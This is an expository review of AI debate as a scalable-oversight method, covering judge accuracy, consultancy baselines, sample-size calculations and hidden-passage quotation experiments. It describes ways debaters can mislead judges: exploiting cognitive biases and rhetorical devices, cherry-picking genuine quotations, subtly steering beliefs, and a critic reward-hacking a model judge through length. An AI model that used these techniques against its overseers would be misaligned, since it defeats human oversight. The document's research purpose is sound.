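# Designing AI debates that people can judge accurately

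## AI debate and the question of how people should judge it

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people overseeing them. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge who is less expert than either of them reads the exchange and picks the answer they think is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, proposed the idea as a way to train AI. Debate is one of the methods researchers call scalable oversight, which aim to get accurate human feedback on work that people cannot check directly.

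Developers train language models partly on human ratings. If raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training rewards answers that merely sound right. Irving and colleagues ranked tasks by difficulty. People can do the easiest tasks themselves, and an AI system can copy them. People cannot do the next group, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, but they can recognise a good result. In still harder tasks, answers may have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second AI system could point out a flaw, but it may be mistaken, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and the second a chance to answer that reply. In a debate, the two systems continue this exchange until the person has enough information to decide.

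### The debate game

In an AI debate, two debaters see the same question, and each states an answer. They take turns making statements, up to a set limit. A judge then reads the whole exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debaters earn a reward only for winning, not for honesty as such. The game is zero-sum, so if the judge picks the first debater with probability *p*, training pushes the first debater to raise *p* and the second to lower it. A single system can learn both roles by playing against itself, as Go programs do, and after training it can give its answer without holding a debate.

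In the original game, both debaters may defend the same answer, but most later experiments assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one. Irving and colleagues also did this in their own tests, reasoning that honesty is the best strategy if an honest debater beats every liar.

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call the central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Where the claim holds, a debater who lies gives the opponent a winning reply, so each side does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Experiments are needed to find out whether the claim holds for a given kind of question and a given kind of judge, since Irving and colleagues did not offer it as a theorem.

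### How one exchange can stand for many

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, illustrate the debate game with a user who asks an AI assistant where to go on holiday. One debater, Red, says Alaska, and the other, Blue, says Bali. Red objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Blue answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. Red has nothing to add, and Bali wins.

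This exchange leaves out nearly everything relevant to the choice, including the cost, the jet lag and most facts about the weather. Red could instead have said that Bali is too hot, and Blue could have replied that the user prefers too hot to too cold. Red could then have pointed out that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Blue could have replied that it is January. All the possible exchanges together form a tree with far too many branches for anyone to read.

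One branch can represent the others because Red chose it. Red's goal is to win, and a capable Red can predict which objections will survive a reply. If Red picks the passport objection and still loses, the objections about heat and jet lag would presumably have failed too. An amateur watching two professionals play Go reasons similarly. The amateur cannot evaluate the moves, but the result of one game is evidence about which player is stronger.

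The inference depends on the debaters' skill. Irving and Askell concede that if debaters are bad at foreseeing which lines of argument will win, important arguments never come up and the answers get worse. They hope that lying would still be a losing strategy as long as the two sides are evenly matched. The inference also requires debaters to stick to their first answer, which would be odd in ordinary conversation, where a later suggestion might be the best one. In the 2018 version of the example, a debater who drops Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii should lose, because Bali was enough to defeat Alaska.

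### Following an argument one could not have made

Debate could help people judge questions they couldn't answer themselves, because checking a step is often easier than finding it. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below some large number. She states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together determine the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to a half with a wrong count. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process. For a range of about a million numbers, twenty halvings narrow the dispute to a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime.

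The general result comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. Replace the judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question *q*. Working alone, *H* can settle the problems in the class P. If one debater may supply a supporting statement *x*, the judge can settle any question of the form "there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) accepts", which is the class NP. Let an opponent reply with *y*, and the condition becomes

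∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*),

so that Alice wins if she has a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". With a number of turns that grows polynomially, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since people are not algorithms and no real debater plays perfectly. Their closest human example is a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow their dispute to whether the free functor from sets to groups is unique. Both accept that it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the conclusion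 follows. Irving and colleagues expected the example to make readers uneasy, and they asked whether a debater could use a flawed step that looks logical.

### Debate as an amplifier of the judge

The judge may also err on simple steps. When OpenAI announced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), it conceded that people might be poor judges, either because even the simplest disputed facts are too hard for them or because they believe what they want to believe.

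Irving and Askell think of debate as amplifying a judge's strengths or weaknesses. A judge who is biased, but will correct the bias when someone points it out, could end up giving unbiased verdicts. If a judge can check facts but does not know where to look, the honest debater can show them. But if the judge welcomes misleading evidence for what they already believe and resists hearing why it misleads, the winning strategy is to supply more of it. Training would then produce debaters that specialise in exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

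This suggests that debate would work with judges above some threshold of ability and fail with judges below it. In a 2018 talk, Askell described the threshold as a level of "rationality and goodness" and called the hypothesis speculative. The 2019 paper also calls the threshold model only an intuition, and leaves open whether people are above or below the threshold. It gives two ways the model could fail. The range of ability between clear success and clear failure might be very wide, or the threshold might vary so much from question to question that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

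*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetorical devices sway human judges. Each of 369 participants judged one AI-written debate about a detective puzzle, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to use a rhetorical device: anchoring the reader on early information, fallacies, needless jargon or sheer length. Verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points toward the side using the device (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), though no single device had a statistically significant effect. Two features of the design limit what the result shows. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six language models, so they tested rhetoric that was already likely to persuade. They also left the opponent's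 speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not expose the device, as debate relies on opponents to do. The study does establish that such devices can sway people when nobody points them out.

Theorists have tried to design debates that work even when the human judge makes mistakes. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes a protocol from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which a debater with unlimited computing power can win if and only if it has an argument that holds up when a fraction ε of the human judgments are wrong. A reader of the post asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions people would want debate to settle have no known answers to check the judgments against.

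### What experiments compare

Experiments therefore use questions with known answers. Researchers measure judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge's final choice is correct, and usually compare debate with consultancy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings. A single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge may ask questions. With people in every role, judge accuracy was 84% in debate and 74% in consultancy.

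Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) warn in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that consultancy is probably an easy baseline for debate to beat, because the adviser argues for the wrong answer so often. They also tested open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to argue for. Their judges, which were language models standing in for people, found the adviser equally convincing whether it had chosen the right or the wrong answer.

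Debaters must also have some advantage over the judge. The easy way to give them one is information asymmetry, which lets the debaters see material that the judge cannot, such as the science-fiction stories that Michael and colleagues used. Irving and colleagues did the same in the first debate experiment, in 2018, with an image classifier instead of a person as the judge. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing its pixels. From six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the games if the liar had to name its false digit in advance and 74.4% if it did not, a large difference from a change to the rules alone.

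In capability asymmetry, the debaters reason better or know more than the judge, whatever material each can see. This is closer to the situation debate is meant for. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) formalize it in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* by giving each participant a capability κ, with accuracy without help rising with κ. The asymmetry holds when the judge's κ is lower than the stronger debater's. They consider information asymmetry a poor proxy for capability asymmetry, since a judge with all the relevant knowledge can still fall for a lie too sophisticated to see through.

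The results depend on the kind of gap between debaters and judge. Kenton and colleagues found that model judges were more accurate with debate than alone when the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, but the advantage was small or absent when nothing was hidden. People have done somewhat better when the gap is in capability. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a strong model debated unfamiliar scientific and technological topics before lay judges. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy brought no improvement. This is evidence that people can be above the threshold on some questions, but 57.6% is a modest score for a choice between two answers.

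### Restricting debate to what people judge well

Irving and Askell note that whether judges are good enough depends on the type of question, the judges' training and what the debaters are allowed to say. Designers can most easily change the last of these, and Irving and Askell ask social scientists whether some restrictions on debate would make it easier to judge. They suggest that people might do better with "calm, factual statements" and worse with debates designed to trigger strong emotions, but add that the reverse could be true. In either case, they propose finding out which styles people judge well and holding AI debaters to those.

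Some evidence suggests that emotion can also improve judgment. The 2018 paper cites a psychological study by Goel and Vartanian in which strong negative emotions reduced belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Tone may also carry information. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda that draws on Irving and Askell's questions, notes that laypeople can judge an expert's trustworthiness from tone, confidence and crispness, and lists as an open problem whether AI systems give off similar signals. A rule that imposes one even tone on both debaters would remove any such signals, but it would help if tone mainly misleads judges.

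Irving and Askell saw in two debates how much structure matters. In the first, an informal debate between experts on theoretical computer science, the lay judge believed the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. In the next debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest side. Two trials are only anecdotal evidence, but they show a failure that the format caused and that a different format could plausibly fix.

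Designers can set more than the debaters' style. They can use consensus framing instead of a contest, as Jiang and colleagues do when they tell the two sides to find the right answer together and let either change position. They can give the judge checkable evidence that no debater can fake, such as the verified quotations of Michael and colleagues, which the system confirms are in the source text and highlights for the judge. They can also set turn rules, which determine who speaks when and for how long. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer because their AI critic was learning to beat a model judge by writing at length. Finally, designers can choose who judges and how to combine several verdicts. Carro and colleagues got their highest human accuracy from groups whose members cast weighted votes.

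## Measuring whether people judge a debate format accurately

A designer can test any of these rules by measuring judge accuracy, but the score alone is hard to interpret. A score of 70% might mean that the format works, that the questions were easy, that the dishonest debater was a poor liar, or that the judges would have done equally well by trusting a single AI adviser. To rule out the other explanations, the experimenter has to choose the questions, then the debaters, then the comparison conditions before the first debate.

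### Choosing questions

Irving and Askell list nine criteria for a good test. Each question needs a known true answer and a plausible false one, and the judge must not know in advance which is true. If the truth is obvious, the honest side wins even with a poor judge. These requirements conflict, because a layperson may be able to guess an answer that experts agree on.

The judge also needs some facts to check, either by recognising them as true or by looking them up. Irving and Askell give the example of a coin flip that only the debaters can see. One says heads, the other says tails, and nothing either of them adds can help the judge. A question can also be too easy to settle. If one debater can write out a full proof within the word limit, the opponent's replies make no difference, so the experiment doesn't test debate. Choices between simple gambles may have this problem, because a short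 expected-value calculation can prove the answer.

Another criterion is that there should be no "tells", signs of lying that human debaters give off but AI debaters may not, such as tone of voice, eye contact or the extra time it takes to make up a lie. Irving and Askell ran into this problem in a game they built. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see. They draw rectangles on it and argue about what is inside them, and at the end each may reveal one pixel, the only part of the debate that cannot be a lie. In informal play, the honest debater usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller regions. But a judge could also win by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. People struggle to invent details that fast, so a result obtained this way would not carry over to AI debaters.

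Showing judges a finished transcript removes many of the cues that can give a debater away, such as facial expressions, but it also prevents judges from asking questions. In one of Irving and Askell's expert debates, a judge's questions had cleared up misunderstandings. As a compromise, Irving and Askell let one judge question the debaters live, then gave the completed transcript to several others to check that the first judge had not relied on the debaters' facial expressions.

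The remaining criteria are practical. An experiment must have enough questions, judges and debaters for statistical significance, its tasks should ideally be realistic, and some of them should test a known bias. Irving and Askell doubt that one experiment can meet all nine criteria, and suggest starting with artificial tasks and moving towards realistic ones.

The question set in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) meets most of them. Its two-option questions cover contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language that few people know. Experts wrote the Lojban questions and helped to adapt the others from specialist materials, so that nobody could find an answer by pasting the question into a search engine. The correct answer was option A exactly half the time, both among the questions the AI model answered correctly and among those it got wrong,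 so favoring A could not help. In one experiment in an extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants scored 55% before they received any help, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Low starting accuracy matters because judges who know things the AI doesn't can make a protocol look better than it is. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a language model answered factual questions better than either the people or the model did alone. Participants did best when they didn't talk to the model, and each extra turn of conversation was associated with slightly lower odds of a correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, though people may also have talked longer about questions they found hard. If Recchia and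 colleagues are right, the gain from combining people and models would shrink as models learned what people know, and it would not show that anyone could catch a model's mistakes.

### Choosing debaters

Measuring the debaters' advantage over the judge is safer than assuming it. Researchers can measure it by asking the judge and the debating model the same questions separately. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Elasky and colleagues that, when no information is hidden from the judge, debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

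Skill at debating matters as well as knowledge. Irving and Askell ask, "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?" They stress the word "winning" because even if honest debaters win when debaters are recruited at random, more practised debaters might still learn to lie successfully to the same judge. The debaters therefore have to become as good as possible at winning, through practice or by selecting those who win most, before the experimenter measures the judge. This is expensive, because a change of task may require new or retrained debaters, and it can't rule out a better dishonest strategy.

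Irving and Askell worry most about debaters who are weak on only one side. Experts in most fields have little practice at building a misleading but consistent story, so an honest expert may win because the opponent lies badly. AI debaters can have the same weakness. Kenton and colleagues note that developers had trained all the models in their debates to be honest, which may have hampered the side arguing for the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues worried that a debater assigned a false claim would drift towards the truth and restate the opponent's position in different words, so they required each debater to argue consistently with a broader stance that matched its assigned answer. Experimenters can read a sample of transcripts to check whether the dishonest side defended its answer.

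Even with good debaters, Irving and Askell put limited trust in absolute results. A finding that a format leads judges to the truth with 90% confidence may hold for simple tasks and fail with more advanced AI. They think a relative result, that format A is reliably better than format B, is more likely to carry over. This is a reason to compare two formats that differ in only one rule, using the same questions, the same debaters and similar judges. But relative results can also reverse. A rule that helps judges against clumsy liars may do nothing against skilled ones, or even help them. Relative results also apply only to the formats compared. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that existing debate experiments do not generalise to other oversight protocols.

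### Choosing the comparison

Experimenters need a baseline without debate to find out whether debate helps. The four usual baselines differ in how much help they give the judge.

| Baseline | What the judge gets | Score from always trusting the adviser | What it means if debate does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The question and two answers | No adviser; guessing gives 50% | The debate gave the judge something useful |
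| Consultancy | One adviser with an assigned answer, wrong half the time | 50% | Debate is better than one adviser who is often wrong |
| Open consultancy | One adviser who argues for the answer it prefers | The adviser's own accuracy | Debate is better than listening to the AI's own view |
| Double consultancy | Two advisers who never answer each other | They disagree; guessing gives 50% | Replies help, beyond hearing both sides |

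The judge-alone condition shows how much judges already know. Carro and colleagues measured this without a separate group by asking each judge for an answer before the debate. This uses fewer people, though a judge who has already committed to an answer may be slower to change it.

Consultancy with assigned answers is the most common baseline, and Michael and colleagues used it with judges who had no strong opinion beforehand. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people using AI in practice often have to decide whether to accept one model's answer, as a judge does in consultancy. But a model that people choose to use is normally right much more than half the time, so open consultancy is closer to their situation. It is also much harder to beat when the adviser is good.

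In double consultancy, the judge gets a separate argument for each answer, but neither side can attack the other's argument as it could in a debate. If judges do just as well this way as with a debate, the back-and-forth isn't helping them. Recchia and colleagues report that this baseline was introduced in 2024 by Arnesen and colleagues, who found it the strongest of those they tried.

Advisers also vary in how persuasive they are. The researcher Fabien Roger coined the term open consultancy in 2024 for a protocol in which training rewards the adviser for convincing the judge. Most experiments leave out the training and only prompt a model to argue. In an online discussion of Kenton and colleagues' work, one commenter proposed an easier substitute for training, which is to generate eight arguments for each answer and submit the one the judge finds most convincing. The commenter conceded that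 this is somewhat unrealistic, because it treats the adviser as if it could predict the judge perfectly.

### Measuring accuracy, calibration and errors on each side

Judge accuracy is the main result, but it combines two different abilities, accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Suppose the adviser is right on a share *q* of the questions. Let *a* be the judge's accuracy when the adviser is right and *b* the judge's accuracy when the adviser is wrong. Then

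judge accuracy = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*.

The experimenter chooses *q* by choosing the baseline, and this choice alone can decide whether debate appears to help. Recchia and colleagues' first experiment gives realistic values. Participants talked to a model whose initial answer was right on three of every four questions, and they finished with 71% accuracy. They answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model's initial answer was wrong, so *b* was about 38%, which implies that *a* was about 82%. If they had responded in the same way to an adviser who was wrong half the time, they would have scored about 60%. A debate format with 65% accuracy would then score five points above consultancy and six points below open consultancy.

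The calculation is only a rough guide, because people who know that an adviser is wrong half the time would probably trust it less, and the questions a model gets wrong by itself are likely to be harder than average. Still, the calculation shows why researchers should report *a* and *b* separately. A format that raises *b* helps people catch the AI's mistakes, which is the purpose of oversight, but it may not raise overall accuracy if the AI is rarely wrong.

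Measuring calibration requires judges to state a probability as well as choose an answer. If a judge is well calibrated, about 80% of the verdicts given with 80% confidence are correct. A common summary is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the truth, where lower is better. When judges are well calibrated, developers can discard uncertain verdicts and keep the rest. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reports an experiment with hidden source texts in which human judges were better calibrated with debate than with consultancy, and more accurate at every confidence cut-off. However, a format that improves either calibration or accuracy may worsen the other.

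### Debate against different baselines with model judges

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of baselines, using language models in place of human judges. They sampled 128 two-choice questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In five others, the judge could see everything the debaters could. These five covered college-level knowledge, mathematics, logic, common misconceptions and very difficult science. The last set combined text with images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued every side in the main experiments. The judges were the small open model Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and, for comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

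Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task, but debate compared much less favourably with judges answering alone. When an article was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, but all four judges did best when they read the article themselves. When nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 gained from debate (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1), and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were less accurate with debate than alone. On the image questions, the difference between debate and no debate was not significant.

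A researcher who had compared debate only with consultancy would have concluded that debate helps everywhere. Kenton and colleagues concluded that debate helps little or not at all when nothing is hidden from the judge. Their conclusion rests mainly on the results with GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters.

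They then examined what happens when the stronger model chooses its side. They reused the existing conversations, asking the model each question directly and keeping the consultancies in which its assigned answer matched the one it gave. In open debate, the equivalent for two debaters, they tracked the debater assigned the model's preferred answer, while its opponent argued for the other answer. The model preferred the correct answer on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of the image questions.

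With such a reliable adviser, debate lost its overall advantage. On questions with a hidden article, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well in both, and the weaker judges did worse in debate. However, judges were much more likely to notice that the model had chosen the wrong answer in open debate than in open consultancy. They were also somewhat less likely to accept the model's answer when it was right.

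Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how the verdicts will be used. Someone who needs a single answer from a model that is right 88% of the time may do better to trust the model. Kenton and colleagues had training in mind, and for that they thought it was perhaps most important that the judge notice the model's mistakes.

We can't assume that any of this holds for people. Kenton and colleagues suspected that judging a debate was an unfamiliar task for models trained mostly to answer questions directly, and called for studies with human judges.

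### People with an adviser who is usually right

In two experiments with human judges, Recchia and colleagues used open consultancy as the baseline. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions from the set described above. For each one, they gave an initial answer, discussed the question with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer with a probability. Before the conversation, half of them also read two arguments written by a language model, one for each possible answer. Recchia and colleagues call this a one-turn debate, but it was closer to double consultancy because neither argument responded to the other.

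The model alone answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants who only talked to it ended with 69% accuracy, significantly worse than if they had always accepted its answer (p = 0.003). Those who also read the two arguments reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's accuracy (p = 0.37). The arguments also did not significantly improve accuracy over conversation alone.

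On questions that the model got wrong, people who read both arguments were more accurate than those who only had the conversation (p < 0.001), as Kenton and colleagues had found with model judges in open debate. The extended version of the paper labels this finding exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. Reading both arguments also made people less ready to follow the model. On average, conversation alone moved people towards the model's answer by the equivalent of going from 50% to 83% confidence, compared with 50% to 74% for those who also read the arguments. But the people who read the arguments had worse Brier scores (0.376 against 0.329). Recchia and colleagues explain that confident deference produces good scores when the model is right three times in four.

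People in the second experiment had more time, were paid more and could use the internet. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they stated an initial probability, read an answer with reasoning from GPT-4, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using other AI tools. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, and participants knew the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". For half the participants, GPT-4 also wrote a list of questions they could research to check its answer.

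The list didn't help. Participants who had it scored 73%, and those without it scored 74% (p = 0.19). In both groups, online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. Some said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as a sign that it was correct. The list failed partly because its questions were poor. For the 12 problems GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged only 39% of its suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

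Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them outscored all 106 people in the main experiment. The group was too small for a firm comparison, and Recchia and colleagues had not assigned people to it at random. Still, the result raises the possibility that showing judges the AI's answer first helps them little, even when that answer is usually right.

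Recchia and colleagues tested two protocols, and neither beat open consultancy overall. They also knew of no published test in which any oversight protocol had beaten it with human judges and a leading AI model as the adviser. These findings leave a serious gap in the case for debate, but they are not evidence that debate fails, because neither experiment included a debate in which the two sides answered each other over several turns. Recchia also co-authored *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026).

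The second null result is also stronger evidence than the first. The first experiment collected about 384 final answers per group, but reliably detecting a rise from 69% to 73% would take about 2,000, so the two arguments may have had a modest benefit that the experiment was too small to detect. The second experiment was much more precise. Its published averages and standard deviations imply that the effect of the list of questions was between a three-point drop in accuracy and a one-point gain, so any benefit on those 48 questions was probably too small to be useful.

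### How many judgments a comparison needs

Suppose a designer expects a new rule to raise judge accuracy from 60% to 70%. Two decisions determine the size of the test. The significance level is the risk of reporting a difference when none exists, usually 5%. The power is the chance of detecting the difference if it does exist, usually 80%. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the two accuracy rates and *p̄* as their average, the number of judgments needed in each condition is approximately

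*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.60, *p*₂ = 0.70 and *p̄* = 0.65, the top of the fraction is about 3.56 and the bottom is 0.01, so each condition needs about 356 judgments, or 712 for both. At the $17.50 per question that Recchia and colleagues paid for 20 minutes of research, that would cost about $12,500, though reading a short debate should cost less.

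Ten percentage points is a large effect for a change of style. Halving the expected difference roughly quadruples the sample needed, because the formula divides by the square of that difference. Detecting a rise from 65% to 70% takes nearly 1,400 judgments per condition.

Comparing several styles requires more judgments per style. Four styles make six pairs, and with six tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is well above 5%. A simple correction divides the 5% among the six tests. Detecting the same ten-point difference then takes about 550 judgments per style, or 2,200 in total, up from 356 per style (1,424 in total) without the correction. A designer who compares each new style only with the current one has to correct for three tests instead of six.

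Measuring only one type of error takes even more judgments. If the AI adviser is right 75% of the time, only a quarter of the judgments show whether people can catch its mistakes, so collecting 356 of those takes 1,424 judgments per condition. Including more questions that the AI gets wrong would reduce the total, but if the judges noticed, they might become more suspicious than they would be in practice.

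All these figures are for independent judgments, but judgments are not independent when one person judges many debates or many people judge the same one. If each person judges ten debates, and verdicts by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the requirement rises by 45%, from 356 to about 517. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, accuracy varied much more between questions than between participants. Using many questions is therefore better than collecting hundreds of verdicts on a few. The questions should also be the same in every condition, so that no debate style is tested on easier ones.

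Few research groups can afford thousands of human judgments for each rule they might change. Screening styles with model judges and testing only the best ones on people is a risky way to save money, because it could eliminate a style that people would have judged well. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate helped people but brought most of the model judges no comparable gain. It is safer to test fewer styles and to choose ones that differ enough for a ten-point effect to be plausible.

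## Giving the judge quotations that can be checked

A judge who can't check anything the debaters say has to go by which one sounds better. One remedy is to ask about a document that only the debaters can read, and let them show the judge short passages that software has confirmed are in the text. Two experiments with this design, from 2023 and 2024, were the original evidence for the view that debate can help human judges.

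### The hidden-passage task

Both experiments took their questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset that Pang and colleagues published in 2022. The question writers read a whole text, then wrote questions with four possible answers. Other people tried to answer them, some with unlimited time and some after 45 seconds with the text.

Michael and colleagues kept questions that most hurried readers got wrong and all unhurried readers got right, so the questions were hard but had a clear answer. They left out questions that a sentence or two of the text could settle, because a single quotation might have ended the debate. They also cut the four answers to two, the correct one and the wrong one that readers most often named as the best distractor. Khan and colleagues applied similar filters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.

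The texts are public-domain science-fiction stories, about 28,000 characters long on average in the 2023 experiment. The judge sees the question, the two answers, the arguments and whatever the debaters quote. Since the stories are invented and obscure, general knowledge is little help. Before reading any arguments, judges in that experiment estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, and in 91% of debates their estimates were between 45% and 55%.

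### What a verified quotation guarantees

In the interface that Michael and colleagues built, verified quotations appear in yellow within a debater's argument. A second panel lists every quoted passage in story order, which helps the judge piece the plot together. Khan and colleagues used AI debaters, which sometimes misquote, so their software checked each quotation for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It marked matching quotations "verified" and the rest "unverified." It did not check text that a debater had not marked as a quotation.

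A verified mark guarantees that the quoted words occur in the story in that order, which stops debaters from making up passages. Khan and colleagues point out that without such a system, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer is right, and the judge could never find out.

But a genuine passage can still mislead. The narrator of one story, Corrigan, suspects that a man called Gorb is a fraud: "I wasn't buying it, even if I could appreciate his cleverness intellectually." To show that Corrigan admires Gorb, a debater could quote only the words after "even if", and the software would verify them. Because it ignores punctuation, the software would also verify a character's question quoted as a statement. The mark does not show who is speaking, whether the speaker is lying, or whether a later page reverses the meaning. In a debate, the opponent has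 read the same story and can quote the rest of the sentence, but in consultancy nobody else can supply it.

Debaters can also influence what the judge believes about other matters, even when everything they report is accurate and the verdict is right. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe, and can do so with evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody asked the judge to decide. In the paper's mathematical model, a debater shifts each report by a small amount Δ, too little to change its chance of winning. Over *T* rounds, the information this gives the judge about the other matter grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, until it levels off. This result is purely theoretical.

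Accurate evidence from both sides does not ensure a balanced reading either. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, asked language models to fact-check claims using supplied evidence and allowed them to answer "conflicting". On 150 claims where that was the correct answer, four models chose a side between 21% and 48% of the time. When asked separately whether the evidence pointed both ways, two of the models recognised the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases where they had chosen a side. The models were not judging debates, and people may behave differently.

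### Debates between people

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates on New York University's debate team, to serve as both debaters and judges. The debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's, then took turns. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. Consultants got twice as much space, so that the judge could receive equal amounts of argument and quotation per round in both formats. In debates, the judge saw the latest statements only when both were ready, because liars often took longer to write theirs.

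Judges could ask questions after each round, and they decided when to stop. Their score was

*S* = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the final probability they gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times they chose to continue. The logarithm rewards honest probabilities, because judges who exaggerate their confidence lose more when they are wrong than they gain when they are right. The charge for each extra round discouraged them from continuing until the debaters had revealed most of the story.

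| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Share of the story quoted | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Judges' average score | −0.89 | −1.24 |

Debates led to more accurate verdicts than consultancies and were 68% as long. The highest achievable accuracy was probably about 92.5%, because the debaters thought some of the official answers were debatable or wrong.

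The calibration error is the average gap between judges' confidence and their accuracy, calculated within bands of ten percentage points. Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be too cautious in debates and overconfident in consultancies. Near certainty, they were overconfident in both, and even in debates, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. The scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily, which helps to explain the poor scores in consultancy. A judge who immediately answered 50% and stopped would have scored −1, better than the consultancy average.

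The difference in accuracy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and one more mistaken verdict in the debates would have raised p to about 0.06. The test also treats all sessions as independent, although the same people judged many of them and some questions shared a story. The researchers began the debates in February 2023 but did not develop the consultancy format until June, and the group of debaters changed in between. They ran partial checks for these problems, but the experiment alone is only moderate evidence.

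Michael and colleagues then read every session that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded the causes, often several per session. The percentages they report imply that these sessions were 24 debates and 25 consultancies. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest side, and in 29% the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition. A quarter of the mistaken verdicts came after a single round, before either side could answer the other.

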